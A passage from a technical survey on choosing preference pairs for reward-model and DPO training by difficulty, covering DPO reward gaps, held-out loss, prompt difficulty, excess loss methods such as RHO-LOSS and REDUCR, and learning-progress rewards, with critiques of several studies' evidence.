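Any language model trained with DPO also provides a score gap, since its scores are the changes in log-probability relative to the reference policy. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) computes the signed gap from an existing DPO model and its starting point, then uses it to select pairs for training other models. The preference loss always falls as the signed gap rises, so ranking pairs from smallest to largest gap is the same as ranking them from highest to lowest loss under the DPO model.

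The DPO gap depends partly on response length, because the score is a sum over tokens. If training raised the log-probability of every token by 0.01, a 600-token response would gain 2 more than a 400-token one before multiplication by $\beta$, regardless of content. The pairs that Qi and colleagues selected from one dataset had responses about 7 percent longer than average. But length doesn't fully explain the benefit of their selection. A reward model trained on it reached 75.9 percent accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, compared with 73.0 percent for one trained on the longest tenth of the pairs and 71.9 percent for one trained on a random tenth.

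They justify choosing small gaps by correctly noting that a prediction is most uncertain at a gap of zero and that pairs with large positive gaps contribute little to the gradient. But ranking by signed gap puts first the pairs on which the DPO model most confidently contradicts the label, not the pairs on which it is most uncertain. The contradicted pairs also get more weight in the DPO gradient, because a pair's weight is proportional to $\sigma(-g)$, which rises from 0.5 at a gap of zero to 0.98 at a gap of −4. If the model contradicts more than 10 percent of the labels, the hardest 10 percent of pairs will all be ones whose labels it contradicts.

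Gao and colleagues measure a pair's difficulty by the loss of models that never trained on it. They split the dataset in half, train one model with DPO on each half, and compute each model's loss on the other half. They do this for three random splits and average the three losses for each pair. Holding the pair out matters because a model can memorise a wrong label it has trained on. The comparison models in later sections also rely on the pair being held out.

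The average held-out loss includes every source of difficulty. Averaging over three models reduces training noise but not label noise, since all three losses use the same label. Item response theory estimates difficulty together with each model's ability, in an attempt to separate some of what this average combines.

Some pairs from Gao and colleagues show the mixture. In the three easiest, the rejected response was written in giggling baby talk and the preferred one answered the question plainly. Pairs around the 60th percentile of difficulty had correct labels but involved sums with very long numbers or translation from Japanese into Filipino. Two of the three hardest probably had wrong labels. In one, the preferred response gushed about the football World Cup without answering the question, while the rejected response was a plain yes.

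### Prompt difficulty

The last measure describes the prompt rather than the pair. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting in which a language model writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses become a preference pair. The paper defines a prompt's difficulty by the average score of ten sampled responses, where a lower average means a harder prompt.

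The preference loss depends only on score gaps within a prompt, so it doesn't ensure that a score of 5 on a poem means the same as a score of 5 on a proof. A hard prompt can also produce an easy pair if one response is much better than the other. Still, the average score carries some information about prompt difficulty. When GPT-4o rated the difficulty of 800 prompts, its ratings fell in the same quarter as the average score more than 85 percent of the time.

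Xiao and colleagues also argue that ten samples per prompt are enough, but one of their two arguments fails. They compared the distributions of averages from 10 and 20 samples with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and took a p-value below 0.05 as support, but a p-value that low is evidence that the distributions differ. The difference could still be tiny, because a test on 61,000 prompts can detect very small differences, and their plots do look similar.

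### How far the measures agree

Spearman's correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Xiao and colleagues ranked prompts by difficulty using two reward models with different training data and losses, and found a correlation of about 0.72 between the rankings. More than 9,400 prompts, about 61 percent of the hardest quarter, were in that quarter under both models, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. The correlation was about 0.68 when they kept the reward model fixed and changed the language model that wrote the responses. Replacing one reasonable reward model with another therefore preserves most of the ranking but changes more than a third of the hardest quarter.

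Two measures taken from the same model can agree more closely. Gao and colleagues compared a pair's held-out loss with the training step after which the model consistently ranks that pair correctly, and found correlations between 0.92 and 0.93 for each of four models. But the held-out loss was only weakly related to the score gaps from a separate reward model and to the differences between GPT-4's ratings. Difficult pairs tended to have more negative gaps, but the distributions for easy, medium and difficult pairs overlapped heavily. Two papers that report results for "difficult" pairs can therefore be studying largely different pairs.

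### Four experiments on which pairs to keep

Gao and colleagues used DPO to train four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on only the easiest pairs, those with the lowest held-out loss. They kept either the easiest half of UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-scored responses, or the easiest 60 percent of a smaller dataset. Every model did better than when it was trained on all the pairs. Across the four models on UltraFeedback, including the difficult half reduced the win rate by 9.4 percent.

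Qi and colleagues kept the hardest 10 percent of pairs in each of four datasets. They trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model on each selection and also used DPO on Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter language model. On RewardBench, training the reward model on the hardest tenth beat training it on a random tenth for all four datasets, by 1.3 to 4.0 percentage points. Training it on all the pairs was still better for three of the four.

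Lin, Lu and colleagues ranked the pairs in HH-RLHF by the absolute gap between the two responses' scores, using a reward model that had already trained on the same pairs. They trained new reward models on the pairs with the largest gaps, then used those reward models to train three language models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. The best results came from keeping 40 to 60 percent of the pairs.

The table gives win rates in percent for some of these runs. The first four rows are from AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's. These rates are corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. In the last two rows, GPT-4 compared the model's answers with the dataset's preferred responses, so these rates aren't comparable with the first four.

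| Study | Model | Data | Pairs kept | All pairs | Kept pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | Easiest 50% | 15.1 | 27.1 |
| Gao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | UltraFeedback | Easiest 50% | 18.2 | 24.9 |
| Qi and colleagues | Tulu 3 8B | UltraFeedback | Hardest 10% | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| Qi and colleagues | Tulu 3 8B | Skywork | Hardest 10% | 18.1 | 20.6 |
| Lin, Lu and colleagues | OpenLLaMA 3B | HH-RLHF | Largest gaps, 40% | 64.8 | 69.9 |
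| Lin, Lu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | HH-RLHF | Largest gaps, 60% | 80.1 | 89.8 |

Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look. In the first two rows, Gao and colleagues took the results for all pairs from an earlier paper, so the differences may partly reflect different training settings. Lin, Lu and colleagues report the best of several shares for each model, which exaggerates the gain. Their evaluation used 512 prompts, so the standard error of a difference is around 3 points, and the 5-point gain for the smallest model could be partly due to chance.

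The mathematical argument in Lin, Lu and colleagues is weaker than their experiments. It compares the loss on the one recorded label with the expected loss over many labels. For a pair with gap $g$ whose chosen response people prefer with probability $p$, the two differ by $(1-p)g$. The paper averages the square of this difference by multiplying one average that involves $p$ with another that involves $g$, and concludes that a large $p$ reduces the error. That step requires $p$ and $g$ to vary independently, but the paper itself defines $p$ as $\sigma(g)$. Substituting this gives

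$$(1-p)\,g = \frac{g}{1+e^{g}},$$

which is 0 at a gap of 0, rises to 0.28 near a gap of 1.3 and falls to 0.07 at a gap of 4. A pair with no gap has the same loss whichever label it receives, so the algebra favours very small gaps as much as very large ones.

Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues tried to resolve the conflict in the fourth study, *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* They assumed access to an oracle, a reward model whose scores count as correct, and measured a pair's difficulty by the gap between the oracle's scores for the two responses. They tested reward-model training, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. Easier pairs gave better results than harder ones in all three, especially for smaller models, and the advantage remained when they added noise to the scores. Training on the easiest 20 percent of pairs often matched or exceeded training on all of them.

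### Why the results differ

Different definitions of difficulty explain only part of the conflict. Lin, Lu and colleagues differ from the others in using an absolute gap, which counts a pair as easy even when the model confidently contradicts its label. But Gao and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both rank pairs by a DPO loss, and one group keeps the low-loss pairs while the other keeps the high-loss pairs, so the formula can't be the reason they disagree.

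A better candidate is the model that supplies the loss. Gao and colleagues trained their scoring models from the same starting point as the final model and on the same dataset. When they used a 3-billion-parameter model to rank pairs for a 7-billion-parameter one, the results were slightly worse. Qi and colleagues used an outside model and argue that the choice of model hardly matters, because three different scoring models led to RewardBench accuracies between 74.9 and 75.9 percent. But similar accuracy doesn't show that the three models selected the same pairs. Since held-out loss barely correlates with the gaps from a separate reward model, the pairs that were hardest for the outside model may not have been especially hard for the model being trained.

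The direct comparison between the two methods is inconclusive. Qi and colleagues report better results than a baseline they attribute to Gao and colleagues. However, they describe that baseline as choosing pairs with a large margin and low reward-model uncertainty, whereas Gao and colleagues choose pairs with a low held-out loss.

Label noise plays some part. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4 rejected most of the labels on the pairs with the smallest gaps, so removing those pairs would help even if difficulty itself did no harm. The label-reversal experiment by Gao and colleagues is too coarse to rule this out, because if 30 percent of the labels they reversed were wrong, 70 percent were wrong afterwards. Reversing only the labels that a separate reward model classified as wrong raised the win rate by less than one point. The oracle study is stronger evidence that noise isn't the only cause, since easier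 pairs still did better when the measure of difficulty contained no labelling mistakes.

Model capacity matters too, but it doesn't explain the conflict. Gao and colleagues and Wibisono and colleagues found that smaller models benefit more from easy pairs. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, Tulu 3 reached a win rate of 24.2 percent after training on the hardest quarter of prompts and 29.5 percent after training on the same number of easier ones. The win rates for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were almost the same, at 34.3 and 34.8 percent. The two models have the same number of parameters, so capacity here must include what a model has already learned. If capacity were the main cause of the conflict, Qi and colleagues should have found that hard pairs hurt, because they trained small models, including the same version of Tulu 3. Xiao and colleagues raised that model's win rate from 34.4 to 38.9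 percent by keeping the easiest 30 percent of UltraFeedback prompts.

The share of pairs kept affects how long a model trains as well as what it trains on. On Skywork, a synthetic dataset of 77,000 pairs, Qi and colleagues found that training on a random tenth gave a win rate of 19.6 percent, compared with 18.1 percent for the full set. More than half of the improvement in the table came from using less data, and choosing hard pairs added about one percentage point. On SHP, a dataset of human preferences, RewardBench accuracy stayed between 69.8 and 71.1 percent for every share from 10 to 100 percent, but fell to 62.8 percent when they kept 5 percent. They did not train a model on the easiest tenth, so their results show that hard pairs can beat random ones but not that they beat easy ones.

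Training only on easy pairs can also work less well than training on ordinary ones. In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, reward models trained only on pairs of deliberately good and bad answers led to a harmlessness win rate of 85 percent for Llama 3 8B, compared with 88 percent for ordinary pairs. A mixture ordered from easy to hard reached 93 percent. The same mixture in the opposite order reached only 80 percent, which suggests that hard pairs are useful once a model has learned the easy ones. But neither Gao and colleagues nor Xiao and colleagues gained much from ordering their data this way. The choice of difficulty measure seems to matter less. *Curriculum-RLAIF* ordered ordinary pairs by the gap under the reward model being trained, a separate reward model or a DPO model. The win rates differed by at most 5 points, and none of the three measures was consistently best.

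The choice of benchmark can also decide which pairs look useful. When Gao and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, it scored 14.5 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 30.4 percent after ordinary DPO. They attribute the lower score partly to the missing mathematical pairs and partly to answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60 percent of the pairs raised the score to 28.6 percent. Removing easy pairs can also hurt reasoning. Qi and colleagues trained a reward model on the hardest tenth of Skywork. It scored higher than the full-data model on difficult chat comparisons (77.9 versus 68.9 percent) but lower on reasoning (61.4 versus 83.5 percent).

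Two studies still conflict after all these adjustments. When Lin, Lu and colleagues kept the pairs with the smallest absolute gaps in HH-RLHF, their reward models scored below 50 percent accuracy. Qi and colleagues kept the pairs with the smallest signed gaps in Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, the kind of data that HH-RLHF contains. Their measure should have selected even worse labels, since it starts with the pairs whose labels the scoring model contradicts most strongly. Yet their reward model reached 70.5 percent on RewardBench, against 68.0 percent for a random tenth of the data and 71.1 percent for the full set. The two studies used different scoring models, trained different reward models and tested them on different pairs, and any of these differences could explain the conflict. To find out, someone would have to train the same model on the easiest, hardest and random tenths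 of one dataset under both measures, with enough labels per pair to distinguish close pairs from mislabeled ones.

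## Subtracting the loss of a comparison model

Another way to estimate a pair's difficulty is to measure a second reward model's loss on it. A developer trains this comparison model on other pairs from the same source, then computes both models' losses on the pair. If the label is wrong or people are evenly split, both losses will usually be high. If the first model hasn't learnt the distinction yet, only its loss will be high. Subtracting the comparison model's loss from the first model's should therefore remove much of the effect of difficulty. *REDUCR* (Bankes, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2023) calls the difference the excess loss.

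Let $q$ be the model's probability for the first response, $q_c$ the comparison model's, and $L$ and $L_c$ their losses. As in any comparison of two models on the same pair, the entropy cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}[L-L_c] = \mathrm{KL}(p^*\|q)-\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|q_c).$$

The formula also applies to each pair separately, so a scheduler can use it to choose pairs. A scheduler rewarded for high loss chose the close pair for model B, although B's error was larger on the easy pair. With model A as the comparison model, B's expected excess loss is 0.094 on the easy pair and 0.020 on the close pair, so a scheduler rewarded for excess loss picks the easy pair. Once B predicts as well as A, the excess loss is zero on both pairs and the scheduler favors neither.

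The excess loss still depends on the comparison model's own error. If both models predict 0.50 on the easy pair, each has a model error of 0.495 and the excess loss is zero. Zero is correct if no model of this kind could learn the distinction, as with the tiny score differences in the racing game Enduro, but wrong if the comparison model merely had too little data. The choice of comparison model therefore partly determines what counts as difficulty.

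### Which pairs keep a large difference

The table gives invented losses for four kinds of pair.

| Pair | Model's loss | Comparison model's loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnt | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Learnable | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Ambiguous | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Mislabelled | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.10 |

Ranking the pairs by the model's loss, highest first, puts the mislabelled pair at the top and does not separate the learnable pair from the ambiguous one. Ranking them by the comparison model's loss, lowest first, puts a pair that the model has already learned at the top. Subtracting the comparison model's loss from the model's loss leaves a large excess loss only for the learnable pair.

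The mislabelled row is for two models that are about equally confident in the better response. If the comparison model is more confident, its loss on the wrong label is higher and the difference is negative. For instance, on a mislabelled easy pair, subtracting A's loss from B's gives −1.386, which correctly puts the pair at the bottom of the ranking.

### Reducible holdout loss

The method comes from image classification. In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) wanted to train on the examples that would most reduce a model's loss on held-out data. Training on each candidate in turn and measuring the held-out loss afterwards is far too slow, so they used Bayes' rule to derive a faster method.

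Let $D$ be the data that the model has already seen, $x$ and $y$ a candidate input and its label, and $X_h$ and $Y_h$ the held-out inputs and labels. (For preference data, $x$ would be the prompt with its two responses, and $y$ would record which one the labeller preferred.) If an input without its label carries no information about other labels, then

$$\ln p(Y_h\mid X_h,D,x,y) = \ln p(y\mid x,D,X_h,Y_h)-\ln p(y\mid x,D)+\ln p(Y_h\mid X_h,D).$$

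The left side is the quantity to maximise, and the last term is the same for every candidate. The other two terms are the current model's loss on the candidate minus the loss of a model that has also seen the held-out data. This difference measures how much the held-out labels improve the prediction of the candidate's label, which is exactly how much the candidate's label would improve predictions of the held-out labels. We can therefore calculate how useful a candidate would be without training on it.

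Mindermann and colleagues call this difference the reducible holdout loss, and their method RHO-LOSS. The second model's loss, which they call "irreducible", includes that model's own errors, so it isn't irreducible in the sense of label entropy.

The derivation assumes exact Bayesian updating, which is infeasible for neural networks, so the practical method makes three approximations. It uses ordinary gradient descent, it trains the comparison model once on held-out data and never updates it, and it makes that model small. Mindermann and colleagues tested these approximations on handwritten digits with 10 percent random labels, comparing each version's ranking of candidates with that of an ensemble of five networks retrained to convergence after every step. A single network, still trained to convergence, had a correlation of 0.75 with the ensemble, and taking one gradient step per batch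 instead gave 0.76. Freezing the comparison model lowered the correlation to 0.63, and cutting that model to a quarter of the parameters lowered the correlation to 0.51. Some of the drop arises because each version selects different data, which makes the models diverge. A correlation of 0.51 is fairly weak, so the experiments support the method more than the derivation does.

Freezing the comparison model even improved accuracy. A gradient step on a mislabelled image slightly lowers the model's loss on it. If the comparison model trains on the same image, its loss falls too, so the difference stays large and the program may select the image again. With 20 percent of labels corrupted in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 88.6 percent with a frozen comparison model and 86.1 percent with an updated one.

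Before training, the algorithm stores the comparison model's loss on every training example. At each step it typically draws 320 examples at random, computes the current model's loss on each, subtracts the stored losses, and trains on the 32 with the largest difference.

The next table gives final test accuracy in percent for four ways of choosing those examples. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, and Clothing-1M has a million clothing photographs from the web, most of them labeled automatically and often wrongly.

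| Dataset | Random | Highest loss | Lowest comparison loss | Highest excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87 | 90 | 60 | 91 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% random labels | 85 | 28 | 62 | 91 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% random labels | 50 | 4 | 43 | 60 |
| Clothing-1M | 70 | 65 | 48 | 72 |

Neither loss is enough alone. Choosing by high loss beat random selection on clean CIFAR-10 but not on clean CIFAR-100, where it reached 42 percent accuracy against 54 for random selection. Its accuracy collapsed on both datasets when 10 percent of the labels were random. Choosing by low comparison loss avoids wrong labels but keeps selecting images the model has already learnt. On Clothing-1M, choosing by excess loss reached 69 percent accuracy in 2 passes over the data, while random selection needed 30. Across several network designs, it needed 18 times fewer training steps on average.

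The comparison model didn't have to be good. The one for Clothing-1M was only 62 percent accurate. In another test, a comparison network with 21 times fewer parameters than the main one sped up training at least as much as a full-sized one. Random labelling errors are unpredictable for weak and strong models alike, so even a weak model tends to have a high loss on them. Mindermann and colleagues also got good results without setting any data aside. They trained one comparison model on each half of the training set and used it to score the other half, much as Gao and colleagues computed their held-out losses for preference pairs.

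### Later tests on language models

Results on text have been much weaker. In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) pretrained BERT, a language model with 120 million parameters, and gave every method the same computing time. This included the time spent selecting examples but not training the comparison model. After 24 hours on web text, the validation loss was 2.16 with RHO-LOSS and 2.10 with ordinary training.

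Part of this was due to selection, which made the same number of steps take about 5.3 times as long. Kaddour and colleagues therefore repeated a 12-hour run without counting the time spent on selection. RHO-LOSS now had a slightly lower validation loss, 2.19 against 2.21, but its average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, was also lower, 77.2 against 77.8. RHO-LOSS may have had less to gain because the model saw less than one full pass of the data, so it had few chances to waste time on examples it had already learnt.

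*Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (Fan and Jaggi, 2023) avoids most of the computation needed for selection by scoring examples without running the large model. Fan and Jaggi trained a proxy model with 82 million parameters on held-out text and saved it early and late in training. An example's score was the early loss minus the late loss, which measured how much the proxy had improved on it. They then trained a model with 124 million parameters, starting with the high-scoring examples.

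The average log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, fell from 3.810 to 3.794 in the best setting, a reduction in perplexity of about 1.6 percent. Five of six settings beat random order, and all six settings of the reverse order did worse. The paper also reports better scores on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test, but these are weak evidence because the scores are close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Random order scored 22.9 percent and the reverse order scored up to 26.9 percent.

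Fan and Jaggi also tried a variant, which failed, that ranked all the text together instead of within each source. Most of the top-scoring examples came from Wikipedia and general web pages, and predictions got worse for scientific papers, code and Stack Exchange. A score difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean the same thing for different kinds of text. A scheduler for preference pairs might likewise do better to rank pairs within each category, such as coding or chat.

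Length can distort the difference too. In *DavIR*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) scored instruction-and-answer examples by a language model's loss before fine-tuning minus its loss after fine-tuning on the whole dataset. On Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples, the absolute rank correlation between score and length was 0.75 for one model and 0.83 for another. Dividing the difference by the loss before fine-tuning reduced the correlations to 0.30 and 0.47. A 2-billion-parameter model trained on the 8,000 examples with the highest divided scores won 20.4 percent of comparisons with GPT-4. The model won 15.5 percent when trained on examples chosen by the undivided score, 16.3 percent with random examples and 18.3 percent with the full dataset.

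Dividing makes less sense for a reward model, because its preference loss is one number per pair and not a sum over tokens. It can also give a high rank to pairs that the model has already learnt. The learnable pair in the first table has a relative difference of 0.49/0.69 = 0.71. A pair with losses of 0.010 and 0.002 has a relative difference of 0.80, so it would rank higher even though the model has almost nothing left to gain from it.

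### What DPO's reference policy subtracts

DPO also involves a second model and a subtraction, so it's easy to assume that the reference policy already corrects for difficulty. Write $h(\pi)=\ln\pi(y_c\mid x)-\ln\pi(y_r\mid x)$ for a language model's log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. With $g$ and $g_c$ for the score gaps of the model and the comparison model, the DPO loss and the excess loss are

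$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\ln\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(\pi)-h(\pi_{\text{ref}})]\big),\qquad L-L_c=-\ln\sigma(g)+\ln\sigma(g_c).$$

DPO subtracts log-probabilities inside the sigmoid and then computes a single preference loss. The excess loss subtracts one complete preference loss from another.

Zhou and colleagues point out that a DPO score is a difference of losses, equal to $\beta$ times the amount by which the reference policy's loss on a response exceeds the policy's loss. Both losses measure how well a model predicts the response's text, so subtracting them corrects for how predictable the text is. It doesn't correct for pair difficulty, which concerns how predictable the preference label is.

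The loss therefore still includes all of the label entropy. Whatever probabilities the reference policy gave to the two responses, every pair starts at a loss of 0.693, and even the best policy has an expected loss of 0.673 on the close pair and 0.199 on the easy one.

The subtraction also doesn't remove the loss caused by disagreement among people. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) tracked the score gaps during DPO training on data with conflicting preferences. The gaps grew on pairs that recorded a majority preference, but on pairs that recorded a minority preference they stayed negative and kept falling, so the loss on those pairs stayed above 0.693 and rose.

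Computing an excess loss for DPO requires a third language model, trained with DPO on held-out pairs, starting from the same reference policy. At the first step the policy's loss is the same on every pair, so a ranking by excess loss is a ranking by the comparison model's loss, lowest first. This is close to how Gao and colleagues picked their easy pairs. The two methods diverge later because the excess loss of an easy pair shrinks as the policy learns that pair.

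### A comparison model that sees less

The comparison model can also be one that lacks some of the input. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, train one model with the input and another with an empty input. The second model's loss on an example minus the first's is the example's pointwise V-information, where V stands for the family of models in use. A high value means that the input makes the label much easier for such a model to predict. (The original definition uses logarithms to base 2, so its unit is the bit.)

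Subtracting the loss of a comparison model that receives an empty input can't correct for the difficulty of preference pairs. If the developer shuffles the order of the two responses, a model that sees neither can only predict 0.5, so its loss is 0.693 on every pair, and subtracting that constant leaves the ranking of pairs unchanged.

A more informative baseline is given both responses but not the prompt. Suppose that one rejected response is gibberish, and the loss is 0.10 without the prompt and 0.08 with it. The prompt lowers the loss by only 0.02, because the gibberish is easy to reject without it. If both responses are fluent but one answers a different question, the losses might be 0.69 and 0.20, a difference of 0.49. This difference helps show whether a reward model uses the prompt at all. It doesn't identify ambiguous pairs, because a pair with losses of 0.69 and 0.67 has the same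 difference of 0.02 as the pair with the gibberish response.

The same idea could be applied to Nam and colleagues' summary writer. The comparison model could be a reward model that is given no summary, and the training reward would be the loss without the summary minus the loss with it. On a dog-against-cat pair, a good summary for a dog lover would get a reward close to 0.69. On a pair where the user is nearly indifferent, the reward would be about zero, instead of −0.69 without the subtraction. The loss without the summary is a baseline, so it reduces the noise without changing what the writer learns on average.

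### How the subtraction fails

If the comparison model is so weak that its loss is 0.69 everywhere, the excess loss is the raw loss minus a constant. The mislabelled pair in the first table then ranks first again, with an excess loss of 1.31, and the learnable pair's excess loss drops to zero. The comparison model can be much worse than the main model, as on Clothing-1M, but it must do better on learnable pairs than on noisy ones. Selection by score gap shows a similar weakness. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) compared it with a rival method on two preference datasets, and score-gap selection fell further behind when a less reliable 1-billion-parameter reward model supplied the scores.

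A stronger comparison model doesn't always improve data selection. Zhou and colleagues selected data for a 7-billion-parameter model and compared the result with training on the full dataset, where a score of 1 is a draw. The score was 1.125 when the same 7-billion-parameter model supplied both losses in the subtraction. It fell to 1.01 when a 13-billion-parameter model supplied the loss after fine-tuning, and to 0.825 when the larger model supplied both. Some examples that the larger model can learn from may be of no use to the smaller one. Small comparison networks have succeeded on images, but the main benefit there was avoiding wrong labels, which takes much less precision.

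Wrong labels distort the ranking when the comparison model has trained on them. If it has memorised the mislabelled pair and its loss there is 0.3 instead of 1.9, the excess loss is 1.7 and the pair goes to the top of the ranking. Scoring each half of the data with a model trained on the other half prevents this for random mistakes but not for systematic ones. If labellers regularly choose the longer answer even when it is worse, both halves contain the same bias, the comparison model learns it, and training on pairs with high excess loss teaches it to the main model as well.

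Pairs unlike the comparison model's training data look noisy even when their labels are right. Mindermann and colleagues consider this partly an advantage, since rare examples matter less to the average held-out loss, but warn that the method could neglect minority groups. Bankes and colleagues measured the effect on Clothing-1M, where some classes are much rarer in training than in testing. Compared with random selection, RHO-LOSS raised average accuracy from 69.6 to 71.1 percent but lowered accuracy on the worst class from 39.2 to 27.8 percent.

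Bankes and colleagues address this with *REDUCR*, which trains a separate comparison model for each class, with extra weight on examples of that class, and computes an excess loss against each model. It sums these losses using class weights that grow for classes where the main model does badly on held-out data. Worst-class accuracy rose to 53.9 percent and average accuracy to 72.7 percent. Preference labels only record which of two responses won, so the natural groups in preference data would be kinds of prompt or groups of annotators. The method needs more computation as the number of groups grows, but in one experiment they merged 100 classes into 20 and still improved results on the worst class.

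### Negative differences and single labels

The excess loss can be negative, either because the label is wrong or because the main model now does better than the comparison model. Negative values aren't a problem when a program only takes the top few pairs, but a program that turns the differences into sampling probabilities has to handle them, and usually replaces them with zero. Bankes and colleagues do this because it made training more stable.

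*Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (Sujit, Nath and colleagues, 2022) also sets negative values to zero, then adds a small constant so that every sample can still be selected. Its comparison model is an older copy of the network being trained. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms already keep such a copy, so the method adds little computation. It did better overall than choosing by raw loss on four collections of games and control tasks. But the difference in loss has a narrower meaning than in RHO-LOSS. A positive value means that the network now does worse on a sample than its older copy, so the method mainly finds samples that the network has forgotten.

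Setting negative excess losses to zero brings back some of the effect of pair difficulty, because the negative values cancel the entropy, as models A and B show. On the easy pair, B's excess loss is 0.172 with the usual label and −1.386 with the other, and the average is 0.094. Setting the negative value to zero raises the average to 0.163. On the close pair, the two values are 0.182 and −0.223, and the same change raises the average from 0.020 to 0.109. B's error is almost five times as large on the easy pair as on the close pair, but the average after the change is only one and a half times as large.

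Rankings have a related problem when each pair has one label. A close pair with the more common label gets 0.182, slightly more than the 0.172 of a correctly labelled easy pair, so a program that takes the highest values picks the close pair first. But the bias shrinks with training, because the difference is zero under either label once B gives the same probability as A.

A developer who trusts the comparison model can average the loss difference over both possible labels, weighted by that model's probabilities, instead of using only the recorded label. The result is $\mathrm{KL}(q_c\|q)$, which is never negative and equals 0.094 and 0.020 here. But this average ignores the recorded label, and any error in the comparison model looks like an error in the main model.

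### Cost and evidence for reward models

The method requires three kinds of extra computation: training the comparison model, running it once over the training set, and computing the main model's loss on many examples that the program then discards. Developers can reuse the results of the first two across many training runs, but the third recurs at every step. Mindermann and colleagues estimate that computing a loss takes about a third as much computation as a full training step on the same example, so keeping one example in ten adds about 3.3 times the computation of ordinary training. Even counting the comparison model, the method needed 2.7 times less computation than random selection to reach the same accuracy on Clothing-1M. Extra machines can also compute the losses in parallel.

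RHO-LOSS assumes that examples are plentiful and training time is scarce, as with photographs from the web. But human preference labels are expensive, so a developer may not want to skip nine out of ten labelled pairs. Pairs labelled by language models fit the assumption better.

No one seems to have published a test of training a reward model on pairs chosen by excess loss. Gao and colleagues select pairs using only the held-out loss, without the current model's loss. Qi and colleagues use the gap between a DPO model and its reference policy, which involves no second preference loss. Zhou and colleagues changed the DPO loss instead of selecting data. They divided each response's log-probability change by the size of its log-probability under the reference policy. On UltraFeedback, this reduced the correlation between the objective and the difference in response length from 0.38 to 0.07,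 and it improved a 7-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval result by a relative 8 percent. Every pair still starts at a loss of 0.693 under this loss function, so the gain is evidence for correcting length, not difficulty.

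## Rewarding the change in loss that training on a pair brings

Subtracting a comparison model's loss requires a second model. A scheduler can instead compare the model with its own earlier state, if the scheduler's reward is the drop in loss after the model trains on the pairs it chose. A pair that the model has already learnt should then bring little reward, and so should a pair on which people split evenly, because training can't improve the prediction much in either case. Whether this works depends on where the developer measures the loss.

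The idea comes from research on curricula. In *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (2017), Graves and colleagues trained a network on several tasks and used a bandit algorithm to choose the task for each step. Such an algorithm learns by trial and error which of several options brings the highest reward. The reward was learning progress, measured for example by the fall in the network's loss on a batch after training on it. They also tried measuring the fall on a fresh batch from the same task, and the choice between these two measures matters a great deal for preference pairs.

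### Absolute and relative falls

The table gives invented losses for four pairs, just before and just after the model trains on each. The last column shows the fall in average loss over a set of held-out pairs, where a negative number means the loss rose.

| Pair | Loss before | Loss after | Absolute fall | Relative fall | Fall in held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learnt | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 10% | 0.0000 |
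| Learnable | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 28% | 0.0004 |
| Mislabelled | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.30 | 15% | −0.0003 |
| Nearly perfect | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% | 0.0000 |

A scheduler rewarded for the absolute fall in loss favours the mislabelled pair, because its loss was highest before training. Dividing the fall by the loss before training ranks the learnable pair above the learnt and mislabelled ones. But it ranks the nearly perfect pair above all three, although the model gained almost nothing from training on it.

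This is because a small preference loss is almost exactly $e^{-g}$, where $g$ is the score gap. Widening the gap by 0.69 therefore halves the loss, however small it was. Doubling every score, which changes no ranking, would cut the nearly perfect pair's loss by 98 percent but leave the loss unchanged for a pair with a gap of zero.

Adding a constant to the denominator helps. With 0.1 added, the relative falls become 24 percent for the learnable pair, 14 for the mislabelled one, 8 for the nearly perfect one and 5 for the learnt one. The constant is arbitrary, though, and it doesn't protect against wrong labels in general. If the model learned the wrong label faster and the loss fell from 2.0 to 1.3, the mislabelled pair would have the largest relative fall, at 33 percent.

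### Memorising a pair

Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $\eta$ for the step size, $L$ for the loss on the training pair and $L_h$ for the average loss on held-out pairs. A gradient step changes $\theta$ by $-\eta\nabla L$, so for a small step

$$\text{fall in } L \approx \eta\,\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2, \qquad \text{fall in } L_h \approx \eta\,\nabla L_h\cdot\nabla L.$$

The fall in the pair's own loss is a square, so it can't be negative even when the label is wrong. The fall in held-out loss is negative whenever training on the pair makes the model worse on the others. A large model can lower a pair's own loss by memorising it, for example by connecting an odd phrase in the prompt with the recorded choice, which doesn't help on any other pair.

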